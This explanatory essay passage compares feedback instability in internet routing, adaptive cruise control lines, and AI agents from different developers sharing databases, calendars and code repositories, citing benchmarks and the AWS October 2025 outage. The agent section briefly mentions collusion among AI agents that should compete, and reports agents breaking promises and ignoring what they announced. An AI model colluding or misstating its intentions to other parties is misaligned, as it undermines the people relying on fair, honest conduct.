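Operators can also make routes change less often, whatever the cause. In route flap damping, a router adds a penalty to a route each time it changes and ignores the route while the penalty is high. Suppose each change adds 1,000 points, the penalty halves every 15 minutes, and the router starts ignoring a route at 2,000 points and uses it again once the penalty falls to 750. A route that reaches 3,000 points and then stops changing is ignored for half an hour.

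If B ignores C's route in this way, B and C go direct and A goes through B, as in the first row of the table. This lasts until the half hour is over, when B switches to C and the cycle starts again. Damping reduces the number of changes but does not change the preferences that cause them.

Damping can also penalise a good route that has merely changed a few times in quick succession. Anwar and colleagues announced test routes to see how networks would respond, and waited 90 minutes between changes, partly to avoid damping.

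A simpler tool is a timer that makes a router wait before sending a neighbour another update. The default wait was 30 seconds in early versions of BGP. The timer would slow the cycle but not end it. Ninety per cent of the operators in Gill and colleagues' survey had turned it off.

About three quarters of them used a rule that favours the oldest route, and one wrote that they would "gladly take the route that isn't flapping". But routers apply this rule only to break ties, and A, B and C have no ties because each has given its neighbour's route a higher preference.

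### String stability

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance to the car ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts its own car's speed to keep a gap. Carmakers usually define the gap as a time, so the distance grows with speed. The international standard ISO 15622 recommends 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, according to Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux's *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025).

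A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance in speed shrinks as it passes from each car to the one behind. If it grows, a small dip at the front can become a stop further back. Suppose the first car in a line slows by 5 mph and then speeds up again, and each car behind it dips 10 per cent further than the one ahead. The twentieth follower slows by

5 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 34 mph

| Change per car | First follower | Tenth follower | Twentieth follower |
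|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 4.5 mph | 1.7 mph | 0.6 mph |
| Grows by 10% | 5.5 mph | 13 mph | 34 mph |

At 60 mph, the twenty-seventh follower would have to stop. The driver of the first follower would hardly notice anything wrong, because that car slows by only half a mile an hour more than the car ahead. As with the Amazon prices and the fund company's sales in 2010, the outcome depends on whether a factor is above or below 1.

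### Seven cars on sale in 2018

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes and found that none was string stable. They had no access to the software, so they inferred its behaviour from how each car drove. A lead car drove set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, while the test car followed on ACC and satellite receivers tracked both cars. The tests covered more than 1,200 miles.

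The researchers then fitted a simple model to each car:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − g₀ − T × speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here g₀ is the gap the car would keep at a standstill and T is the time gap. The constants k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the car corrects an error in its distance and a difference in speed, respectively. The model also includes a sensor delay of up to a second.

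Korbmacher and colleagues give a general condition for string stability. For this model, without the delay, it becomes

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted, the left side is between 0.3 and 0.9 for every car at both its shortest and longest gap settings, far below 2 even before allowing for the delay. In their own analysis, which included the delay, all 14 combinations of car and gap setting were unstable.

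In a test of this result, seven identical cars from one of the makes followed a lead car with ACC set to the shortest gap. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead, and the last dropped below 25 mph, at which point its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. The dip in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. The fitted model had underestimated the final dip, predicting 21 mph.

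By the same formula, that model of car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8 to reach 2, or would have to respond three and a half times as strongly to differences in speed. A longer gap takes up road space and makes other drivers more likely to cut in. A stronger response makes the ride jerkier and could overshoot if the sensor readings are nearly a second old. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that carmakers have chosen comfort and smooth driving over string stability.

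The finding was not entirely new. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) quotes a 2003 study of three cars that had already predicted substantial overshoots. Human drivers also amplify disturbances, so the finding does not prove that ACC makes traffic worse. In a well-known Japanese experiment, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues cautioned that ACC might still do better than human drivers, a comparison they had not tested.

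### Lines of different makes

Lines of mixed makes have also proved unstable. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) drove ten cars of seven brands, including Tesla, BMW and Toyota, behind a lead car at a test track in Hungary. They drove at 30 to 60 km/h and varied the order of the cars and their gap settings. The lines were string unstable, and several times a driver or an automatic emergency brake had to intervene to prevent a possible crash.

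Seven cars from four makes drove almost 500 km in a line on public roads. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds oscillated. In 2019 AA4CC, a team at the Czech Technical University, found the same instability when volunteers drove their own cars along an airport taxiway. Donà, Mattas and colleagues warned in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (2024) that at short gaps some current cars may fail even a simpler kind of stability than string stability.

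Identical cars fail in this way too, so these failures don't require a clash between makes. Each car responds only to the one ahead, so the growth of a disturbance along a line is roughly the product of the factors by which each car multiplies it. If one car multiplies a dip in speed by 1.2 and another by 0.9, together they multiply it by 1.08, in either order. A line of mixed makes therefore gives a result somewhere between those of lines of each make alone. A few cars that shrink disturbances can also make up for others that amplify them. For example, one car that halves a dip cancels the growth from seven cars that each increase it by 10 per cent.

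### Cars that damp traffic waves

Researchers have used this effect to calm traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment with 21 cars on a circular track, where stop-and-go waves had formed. Traffic became noticeably smoother when one car switched to a controller that kept a large gap. The circular track made the test demanding because the wave kept returning to that car. If each of the other 20 cars amplified the wave by 10 per cent, that car would have to remove about 85 per cent of it on every lap to stop it growing.

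A much larger test put 100 specially equipped vehicles into ordinary highway traffic, some of them using a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a 2025 paper on the controller found that it improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. The test was more realistic than one on a circular track, but its results are harder to interpret because nobody can observe the same traffic on the same day without the 100 vehicles.

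Cooperative ACC can also damp disturbances. A car receives the speed and acceleration of cars ahead by radio, so it can start braking before the gap has visibly changed. In one comparison, a line of four cars was unstable with ordinary ACC but stable with cooperative ACC. Another test cut the time gap between cars to 0.6 seconds, from the usual range of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a line of four connected vehicles in which each follows the two ahead of it. The design limits a vehicle's response to each vehicle it follows to at most half of that vehicle's disturbance, so the two together cannot produce a larger disturbance. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) considers older cars, which would take many years to leave the road without retrofitting.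 Its design saves space by keeping the same gap at every speed, but a line of cars with a constant gap cannot be string stable unless the cars communicate.

Cooperative ACC, like other car-to-car radio systems, works only if the car ahead has a compatible radio. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, propose using radar to track the second car ahead as well as the first. They found this sufficient for string stability in a wide range of scenarios. A carmaker could introduce it without waiting for its competitors.

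### Limits on preferences and limits on response

A standard for routing would limit which routes operators may prefer and announce. Each operator can check its own settings against the first two Gao-Rexford conditions. Only the ban on circles of providers involves other networks, and Gao and Rexford propose checking it with a public register of who is whose provider, which a computer can quickly search for circles. Operators would not have to reveal their policies and would still choose their own routes.

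A standard for cruise control would limit a car's measured response. A testing laboratory could drive a lead car through dips in speed of various sizes and durations, and approve the following car only if its speed never dropped by more than the lead car's. The maker could keep its software secret and choose how to meet the standard. Korbmacher and colleagues report that longer gaps help, but a rule about gaps alone would not be enough, since the cars that Gunter and colleagues tested were unstable even at gaps of about two seconds.

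Testing one car at a time is enough for adaptive cruise control because disturbances travel only backwards along the line of cars. If every car shrinks them, a line with any mixture of makes will too. In the ring of networks, A's choice affects C, then B, and then A again, so testing A alone could not reveal the oscillation.

The car test would have to be precise, however. If a disturbance grows by 2 per cent with each car, the growth is easy to miss in a single test, but the disturbance nearly triples over 50 cars. The test would also have to cover every gap setting and a range of speeds, because the same controller can behave differently at different settings and speeds, as Ciuffo and colleagues note.

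Carmakers have less reason than internet operators to accept such a limit voluntarily. An operator makes money by preferring customer routes, while a carmaker that gives up some comfort for string stability mainly benefits the drivers behind its customers. Ciuffo and colleagues found that the law set no requirements for selling ACC, because it counts as a comfort feature that the driver supervises. They recommend requiring string stability for ACC and all later automated driving systems.

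## AI software agents from different developers on shared systems

A language model can act as an agent if its developer gives it tools, such as commands that edit files, search a database or book an appointment. People and companies choose these agents separately and then use them on the same systems. Two programmers' coding agents may edit the same code repository, two assistants may look for a free hour in one doctor's calendar, and shopping agents from several developers may order from one shop.

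These agents compete for access to a locked file, the last item in stock or an appointment slot, rather than for space on a narrow street. They can also exceed a request quota, which limits how many requests a service accepts per minute.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines miscoordination as a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. It distinguishes this from conflict, where the agents' goals differ, and from collusion, where agents cooperate although they should compete. Miscoordination can arise when agents have incompatible strategies or meet too rarely to learn about each other. The paper's suggested remedies include communication, shared conventions and better models of other agents.

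### Two locks in opposite orders

Suppose an agent has to lock both the customers table and the orders table in a shop's database before it can change either. One developer's agents lock the customers table first, and another's lock the orders table first. If one of each starts at the same moment, each locks its first table and then waits forever for the other agent to release the second. Two agents from the same developer avoid this deadlock because they lock the tables in the same sequence.

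An ordinary database can resolve a deadlock by finding the loop in its wait-for graph, cancelling one agent's work and undoing any half-finished changes. Deadlocks are harder to resolve when the locks belong to different companies. If one travel agent holds the last seat on a flight and needs the last hotel room, while another holds the room and needs the seat, neither the airline nor the hotel has the whole graph. Both holds may expire after 15 minutes, but if the agents then repeat the same steps, the deadlock becomes a livelock.

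### The dining philosophers

Computer scientists have studied a larger version of this problem since Edsger Dijkstra introduced it in 1965. In it, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both of the forks beside them to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right, each waits for a fork that a neighbour is holding.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) put copies of one language model in all five seats. At each step, an agent could take either fork, put down what it held or wait. In the simultaneous version, all five agents chose before any of them moved. In the sequential version, they took turns and saw the results of earlier choices. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in deadlock, with each percentage based on 20 or 30 runs.

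| Model in every seat | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, with messages | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 65 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 60 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 93 | 0 |
| Random moves | 13 | – | 0 |

Every model did worse than random moves when the agents chose simultaneously. Claude's sequential figure is a little misleading because its agents mostly waited too much and ran out of time, which the researchers also counted as deadlock.

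In a transcript from a three-seat table, three GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked because they reasoned alike. Each decided to follow a "consistent order" and take the right fork first. But "right" means a different fork for each agent, so each got one fork and none could eat. A consistent order prevents deadlock if it applies to the forks themselves, for example if every agent takes the lower-numbered fork first.

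If each of n agents takes the right fork with probability p and otherwise the left, the chance that they all choose the same side on the first move is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Agents at the table | Each chooses by coin toss | Each chooses right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

This helps explain why deadlock was more common at small tables. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95 per cent of runs with three seats, and Gemini deadlocked in 10 per cent of runs with ten.

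Letting agents send one message per step did not reliably help. The messages arrived a step late, and GPT-5.2 agents did what they had announced only 29 per cent of the time. When Gemini agents held three rounds of discussion before each move, they had no deadlocks in 20 runs, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model.

A paragraph of instructions worked as well and added no overhead. It told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left. The five agents deadlock when each holds exactly one fork, which can happen only if they all hold the right one or all hold the left, and this rule prevents both. Gemini again had no deadlocks in 20 runs, and the group ate five times as many meals per step as before. Telling agents to wait a turn or two at random also prevented deadlock, but the agents ate much less.

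Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested newer models under different rules, with agents taking turns in a random order. GPT-5.4 deadlocked in 53 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 in 10 per cent each. Mistral-Small deadlocked in 17 per cent, but its agents never ate. It still scored 0.83 on the researchers' overall measure, close to Claude's 0.87, because avoiding deadlock raised the score even when no agent ate.

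### Copies and mixtures of models

Both studies used copies of one model at each table. Mixing agents from different makers might help in that setting. Deadlock cannot occur at the table if one agent always takes its left fork first, the others always take their right fork first, and each waits for its first fork before reaching for the second. But in the shop's database, opposite habits cause the deadlock. Whether different habits help therefore depends on how the resources are arranged, as well as on the agents.

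Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, compared pairs of agents running the same model with a pair running different models. Each pair had ten steps to collect eight targets. The two agents chose simultaneously, without exchanging messages, and if they chose the same target, neither got it. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 40.7 per cent of 150 runs, two copies of Google's Gemma-4-26B in 48.7 per cent, and one of each in 53.3 per cent. The results give no sign that mixing models hurts, but only weak evidence that it helps, because the mixed pair's lead over the Gemma pair is within the margin of error.

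There is a limit to what identical agents can do. If both choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight, however well they reason. After each success two fewer targets remain, so the chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

Different labels remove this limit, but only if the agents also have a rule for using them. With randomness turned off, agents named Leader and Follower never finished without such a rule. Yuan and colleagues then had each agent use the scene to divide up the targets and take the share that matched its label. The success rate rose to 100 per cent, and plain labels such as A0 and A1 worked nearly as well. Without labels, the same procedure succeeded in 0.7 per cent of runs.

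The researchers also tested five Qwen agents drawing on a shared pool, such as a fishery, that renews itself unless they take too much. Over 12 rounds, ordinary agents kept the pool going for about three rounds on average. Agents that predicted one another's behaviour kept it going for about four, since they had a reason to take first if they expected others to take a lot. With the procedure for dividing the work, the pool lasted about ten rounds. Agents that share a request quota could face a similar problem, though a quota usually refills regardless of how much they use.

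### Coding agents with separate users

Programmers increasingly give coding agents separate tasks in the same codebase. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a different feature and can message each other. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. Messages reduced the number of clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents left questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful and broke promises.

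The agents in those tasks had a teammate to talk to, but Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents whose users may not know about each other. For example, one user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option to sort it in reverse. Both agents rewrite the same line, and each version works alone, but the combined code must support both features.

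The table gives the percentage of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents satisfied both users. The middle column covers tasks where the two requests change the same code, and the right-hand column covers tasks where they affect different parts that have to work together.

| Arrangement | Same code | Parts that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
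| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two at once, told that the other exists | 26 | 60 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20 | 63 |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's request | 56 | 83 |

Even when each of two simultaneous agents could run the tests for its own request, they satisfied both users in only 38 per cent of the same-code tasks, compared with 98 per cent for a single agent with all the tests. In 58 per cent of the same-code tasks that simultaneous agents failed, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two worked.

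Some pairs agreed on a good design and still failed. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other, and sometimes both avoided the disputed code.

Having agents work one after the other recovered most of the loss and used no more computing than having them work simultaneously, though the second user has to wait. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made them more likely to overwrite those edits. They sometimes took code marked as someone else's recent change for a mistaken attempt at their own task, whereas without the history they built on it.

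Mediratta and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models, but they paired each model with a copy of itself, so the clashes came from separate instructions rather than from different makers.

### Agents from different makers in real repositories

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from five makers' agents. About 79 per cent were open at the same time as another agent's pull request, but only 0.5 per cent of the overlapping pairs involved agents from different makers.

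The researchers took one pair of changes from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge them. The changes clashed in 41.7 per cent of pairs from different makers' agents, compared with 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same agent.

A follow-up considerably weakens this apparently strong evidence that mixing makers causes conflicts. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, compared mixed and same-maker pairs within the same 60 repositories. Mixed pairs clashed 43.3 per cent of the time and same-maker pairs 28.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Some makers' agents also clash more often than others, as *AgenticFlict* (2026) found. From each agent's rate with its own copies, Subramanian and colleagues calculated that mixed pairs should clash 37.4 per cent of the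 time, which leaves little of the difference to attribute to mixing itself.

### Retry storms

Programs usually retry requests that fail. If a service is overloaded, these repeated requests, which engineers call a retry storm, add to the load and can keep the service down after the original fault is over.

Suppose a service can do 100 units of work a second. Answering a request takes one unit and refusing one takes a tenth of a unit. Normally 80 new requests arrive each second, so there is capacity to spare. Then a fault stops the service for ten seconds, and 800 clients are left waiting. If each retries every second, 880 requests arrive in the first second after the repair. When n requests arrive and the service cannot answer them all, the number it answers, a, satisfies

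a + 0.1 × (n − a) = 100

When n is 880, the service answers 13 requests and spends the rest of its capacity refusing the others. Two seconds later, more than 1,000 requests arrive, and refusing them takes all its capacity, so it answers none, even though the fault is gone and demand is normal.

Clients can fix this by waiting longer after each failure, for example by doubling the delay, and retrying at a random moment within that delay. The table shows the service just after the repair, with 800 clients waiting.

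| Average wait between retries | Requests per second | Answered per second | Change in waiting clients per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 880 | 13 | +67 |
| 4 seconds | 280 | 80 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | 180 | 91 | −11 |
| 16 seconds | 130 | 97 | −17 |
| Half wait 1 second, half 8 | 530 | 52 | +28 |

Doubling the delay works because clients do not need to know how many others are waiting; the delays grow until the service can cope. The randomness prevents clients that failed together from returning together. If all 800 waited exactly eight seconds after the same failure, 880 requests would again arrive in one second.

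The last row shows the problem when clients come from different developers. If one developer's clients retry too often, they can keep the service down for everyone, and because they send more requests, they also get most of the responses. A service can prevent this by giving each developer a separate quota, if it can enforce the quota without using much of its capacity.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

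Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had a similar outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to identical programs, all belonging to AWS, that update the network addresses of a database service, DynamoDB. Before applying a plan, each program checks that the plan is newer than the one in use.

That night one program ran unusually slowly. By the time it applied its plan, another had applied a much newer one. The slow program had made its check too early to detect this, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other program then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up. This left DynamoDB without an address, and from 11:48 p.m. nothing could open a new connection to it. The delivery drones' directory avoids this kind of error by comparing version numbers at the moment it registers a plan.

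Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but customers still could not start new virtual machines. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and must regularly renew it using DynamoDB. So many leases had expired during the outage that attempts to restore them timed out before they finished. Each failure added more work to the queue, leading to what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

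AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management computers, which emptied their queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28, three hours after AWS repaired the original fault. The loop was the same as in a retry storm, except that the repeated work came from inside AWS rather than from customers' programs.

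During the recovery, AWS put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so health checks alternated between failing and passing. Automatic systems kept removing equipment, some of it healthy, and putting it back until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m.

AWS said it would improve its limits on incoming work by basing them on the length of the queue. Such a limit is useful for services that AI agents share, because it does not depend on every developer programming clients to wait when the service is busy.

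### What the agent protocols provide

Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to exchange tasks with agents from other developers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client using version 1.0 of A2A must state the version in every request. If it doesn't, the other agent treats the request as version 0.3. An agent that supports only 1.0 rejects requests that use older versions, but its developer can add support for 0.3.

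An A2A agent describes itself in a file called an agent card, and a digital signature on the card helps others check who issued it. Each task has one of nine states, such as in progress, finished or waiting for more information from the client. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that version 1.0 also lets a client list its tasks and so find any it has lost track of. This could reduce needless retries, because a client can check whether its first request is still running before sending another.

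Task states are less useful for finding deadlocks. A task marked as in progress may be waiting for a locked file, but its state does not show who holds the lock. If two agents are each waiting for information from the other, both tasks' states look normal. Systems behind the protocols, such as databases and calendars, can still apply their own locks and limits.

### Database methods or negotiation

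Some researchers think established methods are enough to coordinate agents. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that coordination "is a scheduling problem" and that a planner should give agents that run at the same time separate parts of the code, and merge a change to a shared interface before any change that relies on it. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system that checks whether agents' planned changes can coexist before the agents write anything. Both approaches resemble how databases reserve records and put transactions in order.

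Preventing overlapping changes slows the work, however. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 repositories and found that handling one pull request at a time removed every overlap between files, but made the work take 167 per cent longer in the median repository. Delaying only the requests that a model predicted would overlap removed 92 per cent of overlaps and made the work take 65 per cent longer. Perfect prediction would have removed every overlap and made the work take 33 per cent longer. Much of the delay therefore comes from not knowing in advance what each agent will change.

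Reserving files would also fail to prevent many conflicts. In the same study, 47 per cent of conflicts were between pull requests with no edited file in common. This can happen because the requests started from different versions of the code, and merging them also brings in older changes. A trial merge finds these conflicts and typically takes a fiftieth of a second.

Code changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find such cases. For instance, one agent may write a function that returns a list while another writes code that treats the result as a dictionary. If the edits are in different files, neither a file lock nor a trial merge would catch the problem, but tests of the combined code can if someone has written them.

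Negotiation could prevent such mismatches, but the evidence for it is weak so far. In Mediratta and colleagues' same-code tasks, messages alone helped far less than messages combined with showing each agent the other's request, so the agents mostly lacked information about the other task. Working in turn did almost as well as messages with both requests and used less than half the computing. For now, the better approach for shared code is probably to have agents work in turn where their tasks are likely to overlap, and to test the combined result.

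Negotiation may be more useful when users are flexible. If two patients' assistants want the same ten o'clock appointment, a lock can only give it to one of them, but by negotiating, the assistants might find that one patient would be just as happy with eleven. The calendar still has to lock the slots when they book, because a third assistant may take eleven o'clock while the first two are negotiating.
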